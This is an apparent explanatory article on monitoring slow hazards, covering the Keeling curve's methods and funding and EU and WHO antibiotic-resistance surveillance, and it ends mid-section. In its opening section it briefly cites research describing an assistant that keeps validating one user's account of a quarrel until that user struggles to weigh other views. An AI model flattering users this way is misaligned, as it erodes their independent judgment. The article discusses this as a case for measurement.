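# Monitoring systems that made gradually accumulating hazards visible, and what they imply for measuring AI

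## Why do some hazards need an instrument before anyone can see them?

Monitoring a hazard means measuring it repeatedly, by the same method, so that people can tell whether it is growing and act on it. People can notice an earthquake or a flood without a long series of measurements, but other hazards build up over years from acts that individually do no visible harm and usually do some good, such as driving to work, taking an antibiotic for an infected wound or making one more loan. Monitoring systems now have years of records on three such hazards: carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, antibiotic resistance (the ability of bacteria to survive a drug that used to kill them or stop their growth) and the fragility of the financial system. Some researchers argue that the everyday use of artificial intelligence may create another.

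### How small acts add up

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn coined the phrase "tyranny of small decisions" for large outcomes that nobody chose. His example was the passenger train to Ithaca, New York. Most residents would have preferred to keep it, but for individual trips they took the car, plane or bus, and the service ended. Each traveller could reasonably assume that one missed fare made no difference.

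The ecologist Odum (1982) applied the idea to the environment in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*. Between 1950 and 1970, the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their marshland as hundreds of small tracts were converted separately. Nobody planned the loss, and Odum supposes the public would probably have voted for preservation if asked. The Florida Everglades declined in the same way, as people added wells for Miami, drainage canals and roads one at a time. In both cases, the people making the small decisions had no reason to consider the total, and the higher authorities that might have considered it never did.

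Slowness also makes hazards harder to notice. Glantz points out in *Creeping environmental problems in the Aral Sea basin* that a creeping problem is hardly worse today than it was yesterday, so people have no reason to change their behavior on any particular day. One shrimp pond cut into a mangrove forest looks like a change in land use, but enough ponds destroy the forest, and observers can often identify the point of no return only after passing it. Local people may be the first to notice a shrinking forest. Glantz expects scientific researchers to be the first to notice global changes such as ozone loss or warming, which are spread too thinly for anyone to perceive from one place.

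Recent papers on AI describe a similar pattern. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a very powerful system causes abruptly, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a modest shock causes collapse. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives a more everyday example, in which an assistant keeps validating one user's account of a quarrel. Every answer is acceptable, yet the user finds it harder and harder to consider other accounts. The example is offered as an illustration, without claiming that this happens in every system.

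Their explanation of why such harm escapes notice applies well beyond AI. Investigators can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual shift in someone's confidence leaves no such clear record. Causes are also hard to separate, since a person who grows isolated while using an assistant may be using it because of the isolation. Researchers must also choose an outcome, a duration and a starting point before they can measure a slow change, whereas a test of single outputs usually has an obvious target.

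### A bathtub that fills while the tap is closing

A *stock* is the amount accumulated so far, and a *flow* is the amount added or removed in a period. The water in a bathtub is a stock, and the water entering from the tap or leaving through the drain is a flow. The stock at the end of a period equals the stock at the start, plus the inflow, minus the outflow.

Suppose a bathtub starts with 100 litres of water. The drain removes 10 litres a year. The tap adds 30 litres in the first year and 4 litres less each year after that. The floor under the tub begins to crack when the tub holds more than 150 litres.

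| Year | Inflow (litres) | Outflow (litres) | Change (litres) | Level at year's end (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | +20 | 120 |
| 2 | 26 | 10 | +16 | 136 |
| 3 | 22 | 10 | +12 | 148 |
| 4 | 18 | 10 | +8 | 156 |
| 5 | 14 | 10 | +4 | 160 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 160 |
| 7 | 6 | 10 | −4 | 156 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | −8 | 148 |

The water rises for five years, even though a plot of the flow from the tap alone would show improvement every year. It passes the floor's limit in year 4, when the inflow is already 40% below its first-year rate, and doesn't drop back under the limit until year 8. To stop the rise, the owner has to cut the inflow by two-thirds, to the rate of the drain. A smaller cut only slows the rise, just as halving a government's deficit only slows the growth of its debt.

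The bathtub example is simpler than most real hazards because the water level doesn't affect how fast the tap and drain run. Meadows (1998), in *Indicators and Information Systems for Sustainable Development*, gives epidemics as a counterexample, because new infections increase with the number of people already sick. The bathtub is therefore a better model for carbon dioxide than for bacteria, which reproduce.

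Delay also makes hazards harder to detect in time. During the 1970s, Meadows writes, world production of CFCs, the refrigerant gases that destroy ozone, grew by about 7% a year, enough to double in ten years. A CFC molecule takes ten to fifteen years to reach the stratosphere and start doing damage. By the time anyone could have measured the effect of one year's production, factories were making at least twice as much. Meadows compares this to a nuclear reactor, which is unsafe, however skilled its operators are, if they need longer to notice a fault and insert the control rods than the reactor takes to run out of control.

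### Indicators, baselines and biased samples

An *indicator* is a number measured repeatedly in the same way to represent the state of a hazard. A *leading indicator* changes before the harm occurs, and usually measures a cause or an input. A *lagging indicator* measures harm that has already happened. For the bathtub, cracks in the floor are a lagging indicator. A good leading indicator is the ratio of inflow to outflow, which starts at 3.0 and stays above 1 until year 6. Meadows recommends this ratio for pollution, as emissions divided by absorption, and treats any value above 1 as unsustainable. Whether an indicator is leading depends on the harm. The water level changes before the floor cracks, but it responds late when the owner adjusts the tap.

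A *baseline* is the value against which people compare later measurements, and the choice of baseline can make an increase look small or large. Carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii reached 432.00 parts per million in May 2026, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). That was 1.8 parts per million, or about 0.4%, above the previous May. The World Meteorological Organization compares its global average with an estimate for 1750, and the 2025 average was 53% above that estimate, according to EconoTimes' *Global CO2 Concentration Reached 426.8 ppm in 2025, WMO Says* (2026).

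Without a written baseline, people rely on memory, which is a poor substitute. In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) reviewed 73 studies of what people of different ages consider the normal state of their environment. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures with a clear direction. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers regarded over 80% fewer bottom-dwelling species as depleted than the oldest did. Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance, so the review is better evidence that the pattern is common than that it is strong. Even so, it suggests that each generation may accept as normal an environment its grandparents would have considered damaged.

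The review also illustrates *selection bias*, the error that arises when the cases measured differ from those left out. The pattern appeared in 22 of 23 measures of depleted natural resources, mostly fisheries, and in 24 of 31 measures of climate. Soga and Gaston suspect that part of this difference arose because fisheries researchers often set out to find an age effect, and those who found none may never have published. About four-fifths of the measures came from people such as fishers and farmers, so the perceptions of policymakers and the general public are much less certain.

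### From measurement to response

Every monitoring system needs a quantity to measure, a repeatable method, a baseline, access to the data, publication, and someone obliged to respond. If any one of these is missing, the whole system can fail. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Early warning system* makes a similar point about warnings of natural disasters. It lists four elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication, and preparedness to respond. A failure in any one of them could make the whole system fail.

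Choosing what to measure involves values. Meadows says that people measure what they care about, and that measuring something leads them to care about it. According to Choi (2012), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Public Health Surveillance*, there are an enormous number of possible indicators of a population's health, and planners narrow them down through literature reviews, rounds of questionnaires to experts, and checks on which data are available. The last of these favours indicators that somebody already records.

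A repeatable method is hard to maintain because instruments wear out and staff change. According to *About Essential Climate Variables*, from the international Global Climate Observing System, operators should run old and new instruments side by side for long enough to learn how they differ, recalibrate regularly, keep stations with unbroken records going for as long as possible, and document changes of site or procedure as carefully as the data. In public health, the reporting system is part of the instrument, and Choi lists several ways it can produce a rise in cases without a rise in disease, including better diagnosis, more diligent reporting and duplicate reports. Where no common method exists, estimates vary widely. Glantz notes that published rates of deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon differed by a factor of seven, and that such disagreement lets a policymaker find a figure to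 support almost any decision.

Monitoring also requires access to data. Choi writes that a 1741 Rhode Island law required tavern keepers to notify the authorities when a guest had a contagious disease. This is an early case of *compelled access*, a legal power to require data from those who hold it. In 1874, the Massachusetts health board instead asked physicians for voluntary weekly reports and designed a postcard to make reporting easier.

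Publication can begin generations after data collection does. London's town council began to count plague deaths in 1532, but by Choi's account the parish clerks' counts did not come out as a weekly bill until the 1600s. By the epidemic of 1665, the diarist Samuel Pepys could note that 7,496 people had died in the City in one week, 6,102 of them of plague. More recently, satellites had shown the Aral Sea in Central Asia shrinking since at least the mid-1970s, Glantz writes, but the outside world got confirmation only in the mid-1980s, under the Soviet policy of openness.

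Specialists disagree about whether monitoring includes the response to a hazard. Alexander Langmuir, chief epidemiologist of the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), defined surveillance in 1963 as ending with the delivery of data to those who need to know. Two years later, Karel Raska of the World Health Organization included control of the disease in his definition, and the former CDC director William Foege held that resources should not be spent on collecting data if no action follows. Langmuir's definition is practical because the people who interpret the figures seldom have the power to act on them. Keeping the two jobs apart may also help because an agency that grades its own interventions may be tempted to grade them generously. But a system that ends at publication can work as designed while the hazard keeps growing. Meadows writes that "indicators don't guarantee results", though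 she adds that results are impossible without them.

A *trigger* is a value of an indicator, fixed in advance, at which a named body must act. Slow hazards rarely have an obvious value to choose. Climate scientists long used a doubling of pre-industrial carbon dioxide as a reference point, but Glantz calls that choice arbitrary because nothing in particular happens to the atmosphere at that level. People therefore have to agree on a trigger while the harm is still in dispute.

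### Three cases and a selection problem

Charles David Keeling began the Mauna Loa record in March 1958. *Trends in CO2*, published by NOAA, the US government's atmospheric agency, describes it as the longest series of direct carbon dioxide measurements. International networks estimate antibiotic resistance by pooling laboratory tests on bacteria, most of them from patients. Around and after the 2008 financial crisis, regulators introduced measures of *systemic risk*, the risk that trouble spreads until the whole financial system stops working. They also introduced *stress tests*, which calculate what would happen to a bank or financial system in a specified bad scenario.

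These monitoring systems measure their hazards in different ways. Scientists at Mauna Loa directly measure the carbon dioxide that has built up in the air, and measuring the air does not change its composition. People who track antibiotic resistance sample bacteria, so their results depend on whose bacteria reach a laboratory. Bank supervisors rely heavily on reports from the firms that create the risk, and those firms have a motive for *gaming*, which means changing what they report without changing the underlying hazard. The companies that sell AI hold much of the evidence about how people use it, so anyone who wants to measure dependence on AI is closer to the position of a bank supervisor than to that of a scientist at Mauna Loa.

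All three, however, are hazards for which somebody built a monitoring system and kept it running, so they are a biased sample. Choi observes that surveillance for a newly emerging health problem usually does not exist, and that routine data do not reveal the problem. Hazards that nobody measured have left little to study. The three cases can show where in the process monitoring fails once it exists, but we can't learn much from them about how often slow hazards grow unnoticed, or how many attempts at measurement fail before producing a usable record. These hazards may also be easier to measure than others. A gas has a concentration, a bacterium grows or fails to grow in the presence of a drug, and a bank has a balance sheet. The weakening of independent judgment, one of the harms that concerns Li and colleagues, has no such obvious measure.

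## How did one observatory show that carbon dioxide was rising?

Carbon dioxide has an obvious measure, its concentration in the air, but until the late 1950s nobody could measure it well enough to tell whether the gas was building up. Around 1900 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius speculated that it might be, and from 1938 the British engineer Guy Callendar argued that carbon dioxide from burning fuel might collect in the air and warm it. Keeling writes in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2*, his own history of the work, that they had no solid evidence of a rise.

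### Scattered readings before 1958

Scientists measure carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm), the number of carbon dioxide molecules in every million molecules of dry air. Published values ranged from under 200 ppm near the North Pole to over 350 ppm near the equator and over the continents. Most specialists therefore believed that the level varied by place and had no clear trend over time. The Finnish chemist Kurt Buch gave each type of air mass its own range, such as 150 to 230 ppm for high Arctic air and 320 to 370 ppm for tropical air. A rise of about 1 ppm a year would take decades to stand out against differences that large.

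More stations of the same kind did not help. After a 1954 conference in Stockholm, Scandinavian institutions set up a network of 15, according to *Money for Keeling* (2024), Spencer Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics. The readings varied widely from place to place and from day to day, and one expert called it "almost hopeless" to use them to estimate the total carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or its slow changes.

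Much of the scatter came from the methods. Keeling writes that several nineteenth-century chemists claimed an accuracy of 1 ppm and, when their results varied by far more than that, attributed the variation to the atmosphere. The Scandinavian chemists got values in the same wide range as earlier workers and took the variation as real differences between air masses. The old data also seemed to show a rise about as large as if all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels had stayed in the air. Later work showed that only about half of it had.

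Keeling had begun his own measurements in 1955, as a young researcher at the California Institute of Technology. He collected air in glass flasks, froze out the carbon dioxide with liquid nitrogen and measured its pressure in a manometer. Near midday, when the air was well mixed, he kept finding about 315 ppm. In Yosemite National Park, the lowest value in forest air was 316.2 ppm, and a few miles away over bare ground it was 315.9. He concluded that the air had a steady background level and that local sources and plants caused the variation around it.

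### The analyser and its reference gases

The manometer was accurate but took more than an hour per sample. Keeling wanted an infrared gas analyser, which measures how much infrared light the carbon dioxide in a stream of air absorbs. It could run day and night and draw a continuous line on a paper chart. But engineers had designed it for factories, and even the manufacturer did not claim that it was accurate enough for this purpose. Most planners of the International Geophysical Year, a research program of 67 countries that began in 1957, thought such an expensive machine unnecessary because the published data varied so much that cheap chemical methods would be accurate enough. Harry Wexler, research director of the US Weather Bureau, disagreed. He decided to back the plan after a 15-minute interview with Keeling in early 1956.

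An infrared analyser only compares one gas with another, so it needs a reference gas of known composition. No suitable reference gases existed, so Keeling's laboratory at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego prepared mixtures of carbon dioxide in nitrogen and measured them with the manometer. Every reading on the mountain could then be traced, through a tank of reference gas, to a pressure measurement in the laboratory. Using nitrogen introduced an error, because carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light slightly differently in nitrogen than in air. Keeling and his colleagues were able to correct the earlier readings in the 1970s because they had kept track of how each value was obtained.

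Calibration also allows laboratories to compare their results. Morgan and Keeling (2025) write in *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* that hundreds of groups can measure carbon dioxide with off-the-shelf analysers, but only after calibrating them with tanks of gas whose carbon dioxide content is known. (This Keeling is Ralph, Charles David's son, who has run the Scripps program since 2005.) Scripps led in supplying these tanks until NOAA took over in 1995. Without the tanks, researchers could not distinguish 427.6 ppm from 427.7, a difference that matters when the yearly rise is only 2 or 3 ppm.

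### Choosing which air to count

The observatory stands about 3,400 metres up the volcano, above the lowest layer of the atmosphere and surrounded by thousands of miles of ocean. Even there, about half of the early records showed some local disturbance. Volcanic vents, fires and engines on the island raised the readings, while winds blowing up the slope lowered them by bringing air from the vegetation below. Keeling (1960), in *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere*, therefore averaged only periods when the concentration stayed nearly constant for several hours or more and the wind blew down the slope or strongly across it. NOAA follows the same principle today, calculating its monthly means only from hours with "background" conditions.

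A scientist who discards readings may bias the result. Keeling's rule guarded against this to some extent, because it selected readings by wind and steadiness, which don't depend on whether the level is rising over the years. Other sites provided a better check. On a pier at La Jolla, California, where air from Los Angeles often spoiled the record, Keeling kept only the lowest value of each week. Between 1958 and 1962, those minima averaged 0.42 ppm below the Mauna Loa trend. Measurements from ships and aircraft had led him to expect a difference of 0.20 ppm, so the two records agreed to within about a quarter of a part per million after allowing for that difference, even though the sites and selection rules were very different. NOAA has also run its own instruments on Mauna Loa since 1974. For May 2026, UC San Diego lists averages of 432.3 ppm from NOAA and 432.0 ppm from Scripps.

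### What two years of data could establish

Keeling was not at Mauna Loa when a colleague installed the analyser there in March 1958. The first day's reading of 313 ppm was within 1 ppm of his prediction, a match he later called an accident. The concentration then rose for two months, and power failures stopped the instrument for several weeks. When it restarted in July, the concentration was lower than in March, and Keeling worried that the readings would prove "hopelessly erratic".

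The fluctuations followed the seasons. Plants in the northern hemisphere take up carbon dioxide as they grow in summer, and decay returns it over the winter, so the level at Mauna Loa is highest in May and lowest in the autumn. The pattern repeated almost exactly in 1959. In the 1960 paper, Keeling reported that the swing grew larger towards the north and did not appear in the southern hemisphere, where there is less land for plants to grow on. Once he knew the cycle, he could compare each month with the same month a year earlier. Wherever the data covered more than a year, the second year's average was higher.

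In that paper, the best evidence of the rise came from Antarctica. The South Pole had the longest record, which showed the concentration increasing by about 1.3 ppm a year. The estimate for the northern Pacific was less precise, at 0.5 to 1.2 ppm a year. Mauna Loa gave the most detailed record, but the agreement between two places so far apart made a local cause implausible.

Two years of measurements were enough to detect a rise in carbon dioxide, but not to explain its size. The rise measured at the South Pole was close to the 1.4 ppm a year expected if all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stayed in the air, so a reader might have concluded that the oceans were absorbing none of it. Keeling warned that a small natural fluctuation could produce the same result. By early 1962, a longer record supported his caution by showing that only about half of the carbon from fossil fuels was accumulating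 in the air.

Roger Revelle, the director of Scripps, had hoped only for a reliable baseline that others could check against 10 or 20 years later. Continuous measurement revealed the rise sooner. In Mongabay's *Scientists mark 50th Anniversary of the Keeling Curve* (2008), Ralph Keeling argues that if scientists had sampled carbon dioxide as rarely as they surveyed the circulation of the North Atlantic, convincing evidence would have taken decades.

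### From tonnes emitted to parts per million

The graph of the Mauna Loa data, now known as the Keeling curve, has climbed from 313 ppm at the first measurement to 432 ppm in May 2026. NOAA's monthly average had dropped to 429.12 ppm by July as plants grew over the summer, but it was still 1.25 ppm higher than in July 2025.

Converting emissions into concentration requires knowing the mass of carbon in one part per million of carbon dioxide. The atmosphere has a mass of about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, and a mole of air (a fixed number of molecules) weighs about 0.029 kilograms, so the atmosphere holds about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles. One part per million of that is 1.77 × 10¹⁴ moles of carbon dioxide. Each mole contains 12 grams of carbon, for a total of about 2.1 billion tonnes. Counted as carbon dioxide, the same amount weighs 7.8 billion tonnes, and confusing the two units often causes errors.

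People now emit roughly 11 billion tonnes of carbon a year by burning fossil fuels, making cement and clearing land. A little under half stays in the air, and 45% is a reasonable round figure:

- if all of it stayed, the concentration would rise by 11 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 5.2 ppm a year
- with 45% staying, it rises by 5.2 × 0.45 ≈ 2.3 ppm a year

The May average at Mauna Loa rose by 5.3 ppm from 2024 to 2026, or 2.65 ppm a year, so the estimate is about right. But it rose by 3.5 ppm in the first year, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Passes Another Milestone* (2025), and by only 1.8 ppm in the second. The amount that plants and oceans absorb changes with the weather, especially with El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, so the rise roughly halved even though emissions did not. In *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2027*, the Met Office,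 Britain's weather service, expects an unprecedented El Niño to push the rise toward record levels.

These swings make the curve a slow way to check on climate policy. If the world cut its emissions by 5% in a single year, the air would gain about 0.25 billion tonnes less carbon, or 0.12 ppm. The change between the last two years was more than ten times that. Like the bathtub, the atmosphere would keep filling after such a cut, only a little more slowly.

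### Tracing the extra carbon to fossil fuels

A rise in carbon dioxide does not by itself show where the gas came from, but comparing the rise with human emissions narrows the possibilities. If people emit 11 billion tonnes of carbon a year and the air gains about 5, the oceans and land together must be removing about 6. Nature as a whole is taking carbon out of the air, so it cannot be the net source of the increase.

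Chemistry provides separate evidence that the added carbon dioxide comes from fossil fuels. Carbon has several isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. Plants absorb the common carbon-12 more readily than the slightly heavier carbon-13, and coal, oil and gas come mostly from ancient plants and other organisms that did the same. Burning these fuels therefore lowers the share of carbon-13 in the air. It also dilutes the air's carbon-14, a radioactive isotope. Half of any carbon-14 decays in about 5,700 years, so fuel that has been underground for millions of years contains none. Burning also uses up oxygen, while the release of carbon dioxide from volcanoes or seawater does not.

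| If the added gas came from | Carbon-13 share of the air's carbon | Carbon-14 share | Oxygen in the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Living plants and recent soil | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Volcanoes | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| The ocean | Little change | Small fall | Little change |

Researchers have found a marked fall in all three, which only fossil fuels account for. The carbon-14 evidence is older than the Mauna Loa record. According to AIP, tree-ring studies had suggested by 1954 that fossil fuels were adding carbon dioxide to the air on a large scale. Nuclear weapons tests later complicated this evidence by roughly doubling the carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the mid-1960s.

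The fall in oxygen is harmless but hard to measure, because about 209,500 of every million molecules in the air are oxygen and that number drops by only a few each year. Ralph Keeling developed an instrument that could detect the change. His record also helps to show what absorbs the half of carbon dioxide emissions that doesn't stay in the air, since a growing forest releases oxygen as it takes up carbon dioxide, while seawater takes it up without releasing oxygen.

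### Why people believe the curve, and what they can't read from it

In Legal Planet's *Touched by the Keeling Curve* (2025), a law teacher describes bursting into tears at the board while telling a class how Keeling made the record. Few monitoring data have that effect, and this graph is unusually easy to understand. It has one unit, and a reader needs no statistics to see that the line wiggles each year and ends higher than it began. The method has stayed comparable for 68 years. Nobody has to trust the emitters, since no company or government reports a figure that goes into the average. Winds also mix the gas so well that measurements from one mountain can represent much of a hemisphere, whereas totaling antibiotic use or bank lending would require collecting data from thousands of places.

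Keeling's record shows the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air but not who emitted it, because his selection rule discards readings that carry traces of nearby sources. Finding regional sources takes many stations and a model of the winds. NOAA samples at more than 50 sites and Scripps at a dozen. Morgan and Keeling say that networks like these help to verify emissions independently and to measure how much carbon dioxide the oceans and plants remove. Researchers have also used similar networks to detect banned production of gases that have few natural sources.

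The curve measures carbon dioxide, and estimating the harm from it requires other evidence. In the 1970s, Keeling had to take his estimate of warming from a climate model, which gave 4°C for a fourfold increase in carbon dioxide, or 2°C per doubling. Climate scientists now put the figure nearer 3°C per doubling, so the same readings, which go back to 1958, imply more warming than they did under the earlier estimate. Estimates of damage to crops, coasts or health need more assumptions, which people can dispute while accepting the curve.

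### A record that nearly stopped several times

The program ran short of money within its first year. In November 1958, when funds from the International Geophysical Year were almost gone, the geochemist Hans Suess gave up about $10,000 meant for his own carbon-14 research to keep it going. In 1963 Congress cut the science agencies' budgets, and the Weather Bureau had to stop paying for research not directly related to forecasting. Keeling closed the continuous analyser at the South Pole at the end of that year. Officials told the staff on Mauna Loa that their station would probably close too, although the carbon dioxide work cost only about $100,000 a year.

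The curve has a gap in early 1964 that later measurements cannot fill. Keeling blames disruptions under the threat of closure, while AIP reports that the instrument broke down despite the staff's long hours. The accounts are compatible, and Keeling himself used the breakdown to argue for a full-time technician.

In later funding crises, funders regarded the work as routine. The National Science Foundation told Keeling that it would not support "routine monitoring" indefinitely, and at one point a program manager there demanded two discoveries a year from the record. No agency clearly owned the task either. When NOAA took over the observatory in 1973, the money came from a budget line for "inadvertent climate modification". In 1981 the Reagan administration planned to end the Energy Department's support, but retreated after a congressional hearing led by Representative Al Gore drew public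 attention. In 2013, Ralph Keeling appealed for donations on Twitter to pay salaries. According to AIP, these decades of disputes were over barely $200,000 a year.

In 2025 the threat extended to NOAA itself. The Trump administration proposed eliminating the agency's research office in its fiscal 2026 budget, and *Donald Trump's war on climate science has staggering implications* (2025) described the possible closure of the observatory. Scripps depends on NOAA for a grant, for staff who take samples and for running the site, so Morgan and Keeling expected that losing the office would also end their updates of the curve. They estimated that fewer than 30 people in the world make such sustained measurements. Other records would survive, including one that Australia began in Tasmania in 1976, according to UNSW's *Mauna Loa Observatory captured the reality of climate change* (2025). But the two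 American programs have led the calibration on which the whole field relies.

Congress did not agree, and for fiscal 2026 it gave every NOAA line office more than the administration had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations*. The administration proposed eliminating the research office again for fiscal 2027, as part of a $1.6 billion cut to NOAA's $6.2 billion budget. The House committee's bill would keep the office but give it less money than in 2026. *House panel OKs funding bill with NOAA, science cuts* (Picon, 2026) describes the bill as supporting weather forecasts while slashing climate research. The Senate committee's draft rejects the elimination and keeps funding for the office's programs roughly level, as Gerard reported on November 14 (*Senate releases draft of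 bill and associated documents*, 2026). Neither bill was law by then. In September, Congress had passed a stopgap that funded the government only through December 11, 2026 (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026).

The measurements have continued through all this, and through a volcanic eruption. In November 2022 lava buried more than a mile of the access road, and after a brief pause Scripps and NOAA set up instruments on neighboring Maunakea. In 2023 NOAA staff flew to the Mauna Loa observatory by helicopter and installed solar panels and batteries to restart measurements there. NOAA announced in 2026 that the road was open again, though UC San Diego reports that work at the site remains limited to "mission-critical functions" until planned renovations are finished.

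## How is antibiotic resistance counted, and what do the counts miss?

Resistant bacteria are spread much less evenly than carbon dioxide. One hospital may have an outbreak while another across town has none. A national estimate therefore needs samples from many places. Almost all of those samples come from sick people whose doctors wanted to know how to treat them, so the people who count resistance don't choose who is sampled.

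### From a blood sample to a percentage

Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital with a high fever, and her doctor suspects that bacteria have entered her blood. A nurse draws blood into bottles of nutrient broth, and the laboratory keeps them warm. Any bacteria usually multiply enough within a day or two for a machine to detect them. A technician identifies the species as *Escherichia coli*. This gut bacterium often causes urinary infections and can spread from the urinary tract to the blood. Microbiologists call the bacteria grown from one sample an *isolate*.

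The technician next exposes the isolate to increasing concentrations of an antibiotic and notes the lowest one that stops it growing. To decide whether the bacteria are resistant, the laboratory compares that concentration with a *breakpoint*, which an expert committee chooses using evidence about doses and patient outcomes. If the breakpoint is 2 milligrams per litre, for example, bacteria that stop growing only at 4 count as resistant.

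Committees revise breakpoints as evidence changes. If this one fell to 0.5, the first group of bacteria would be reclassified as resistant without having changed. The European network has therefore accepted only results that use the breakpoints of one committee, EUCAST, since 2019, according to *Antimicrobial resistance in the EU/EEA (EARS-Net)* (2025) from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's disease agency. For much of the data, laboratories send only the category and not the concentration, so when a breakpoint changes, the agency can't recalculate old results the way Keeling corrected his early readings.

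The result goes to the doctor, and later to a national database, where analysts remove duplicates. Patients with resistant infections may stay in hospital longer and give more samples, which would inflate a simple count. If 10 patients in 100 have a resistant infection and give five samples each, while the other 90 give one each, 50 of the 140 results show resistance, or 36% instead of 10%. The European network keeps only the first isolate of each species from each patient in each year. This slightly undercounts resistance, because a patient whose bacteria become resistant during treatment still counts as susceptible for the year.

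Finally, analysts calculate the percentage of tested isolates that are resistant. They can also estimate *incidence*, the number of resistant infections per 100,000 people. One measure can change without the other. If the number of *E. coli* infections doubled and the resistant share stayed at 15%, twice as many people would have an infection that the drug could not treat.

### A European network and a global one

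The European network began in 1998 as EARSS. ECDC took it over in 2010 and now runs it as EARS-Net. It covers eight kinds of bacteria and accepts only isolates from blood and spinal fluid, over 99% of them from blood. Both fluids are normally sterile, so bacteria found there are probably causing disease. Urine and wound samples are harder to compare across countries, because countries differ in how readily people see a doctor and in when guidelines recommend a test. Excluding those samples makes EARS-Net's data on severe infections more comparable, but it means the network collects little information about milder infections, which are far more common.

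All 30 EU and European Economic Area (EEA) countries reported data for 2024, but some reported for only a small part of their population. Coverage was 100% in Denmark, Estonia, Iceland and Lithuania, 29% in Spain, 20% in Poland and 15% in Romania. ECDC divides the reported cases by the coverage to estimate the national total, so each reported case in Romania counts as almost seven. Coverage is also an estimate, since patients often travel for care. If Romania's coverage were actually 20%, its estimated total would be a third too high.

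Hospitals can miss infections even when surveillance covers the whole population. Lithuanian hospitals took 14.6 sets of blood cultures per 1,000 patient-days, while Danish hospitals took 265.8. Countries may define a "set" or a "patient-day" differently, so the gap is only approximate, but doctors who rarely order blood cultures will miss bloodstream infections. ECDC corrects its incidence figures for population coverage but not for how often hospitals take blood cultures, so a country that takes few can appear to have fewer resistant infections than it does.

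Laboratory mistakes matter less for most drugs. In 2025 the organisers of a quality check sent six bacterial strains with known results to 977 laboratories. According to ECDC's *‘Summary report on EARS-Net EQA 2025’ published* (2026), 895 laboratories replied, and 94.4% of their readings were correct. They wrongly reported resistance in 2.6% of readings and missed it in 3.0%. The errors clustered in a few difficult tests. Laboratories got at least 95% of readings right for 68 of the 86 strain-drug combinations, but no more than 80% for seven of them.

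The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System, GLASS, in 2015. Countries join voluntarily. GLASS also covers urinary infections, gut infections and gonorrhoea, so it includes many patients whom EARS-Net leaves out, at the price of samples that are harder to compare. ECDC passes its own data on to GLASS. According to WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025), 25 countries reported for 2016 and 104 countries and territories for 2023. Participation varies widely by region:

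| WHO region | Countries reporting for 2023 | Share of countries | Median resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| South-East Asia | 10 of 11 | 90.9% | 31.1% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 16 of 21 | 76.2% | 30.0% |
| Europe | 31 of 53 | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Africa | 27 of 47 | 57.4% | 19.6% |
| Western Pacific | 10 of 27 | 37.0% | 9.1% |
| Americas | 7 of 35 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

A country counts as reporting even if its data come from only a few hospitals. Only 48 of the 104 reporting countries (46.2%) told WHO that they had all the core components of a sound national system, such as quality checks on their laboratories. WHO also scored how complete the data were, and the overall score was 53.8%. That score is not a share of countries, and it is a coincidence that the two percentages add up to 100.

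### What the latest counts show

ECDC published its figures for 2025 in November 2026. *European officials call for ‘swift and sustained’ action on antimicrobial resistance*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the changes since 2019 for the three infections with EU targets. The first is MRSA, *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists methicillin and related drugs. The others are *E. coli* that resists third-generation cephalosporins, which are standard hospital antibiotics, and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* that resists carbapenems, which doctors try to reserve for infections that other drugs can't treat.

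| Bloodstream infection | Cases per 100,000 people in the EU, 2024 | Change, 2019–2024 | Change, 2019–2025 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRSA | 4.48 | −20.4% | −19% | −15% |
| Cephalosporin-resistant *E. coli* | 11.03 | +5.9% | +16.4% | −10% |
| Carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* | 3.51 | +61.0% | +72% | −5% |

MRSA fell while the other two lines rose, so hospitals taking more blood cultures can't explain the pattern, because that should have raised all three. The fall in MRSA may not last, because Europa Press' *Europa registra un aumento de infecciones sanguíneas por 'K. pneumoniae'* (2026) reports that MRSA has increased in each of the past two years. The differences between the 2024 and 2025 columns are less certain than they look, because countries can correct old data and each new ECDC report replaces the last.

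An EU average also hides large differences between countries. In 2024 the incidence of carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* ranged from 0.02 to 20.31 per 100,000, about a thousandfold. Low rates of blood culture could explain some of that range, but hardly most of it.

WHO's global report draws on over 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections from 2016 to 2023. Its best-known finding, that about one infection in six in 2023 involved resistant bacteria, is based on a median of 17.2% across 93 combinations of infection, bacterium and drug. "One infection in six" is a loose description, because a median gives every combination the same weight, however many patients it affects. For gonorrhoea, the median is only about 1 in 125, yet 75% of infections resist ciprofloxacin, while 0.3% resist ceftriaxone, which WHO calls the last effective treatment that doctors can give without waiting for a test.

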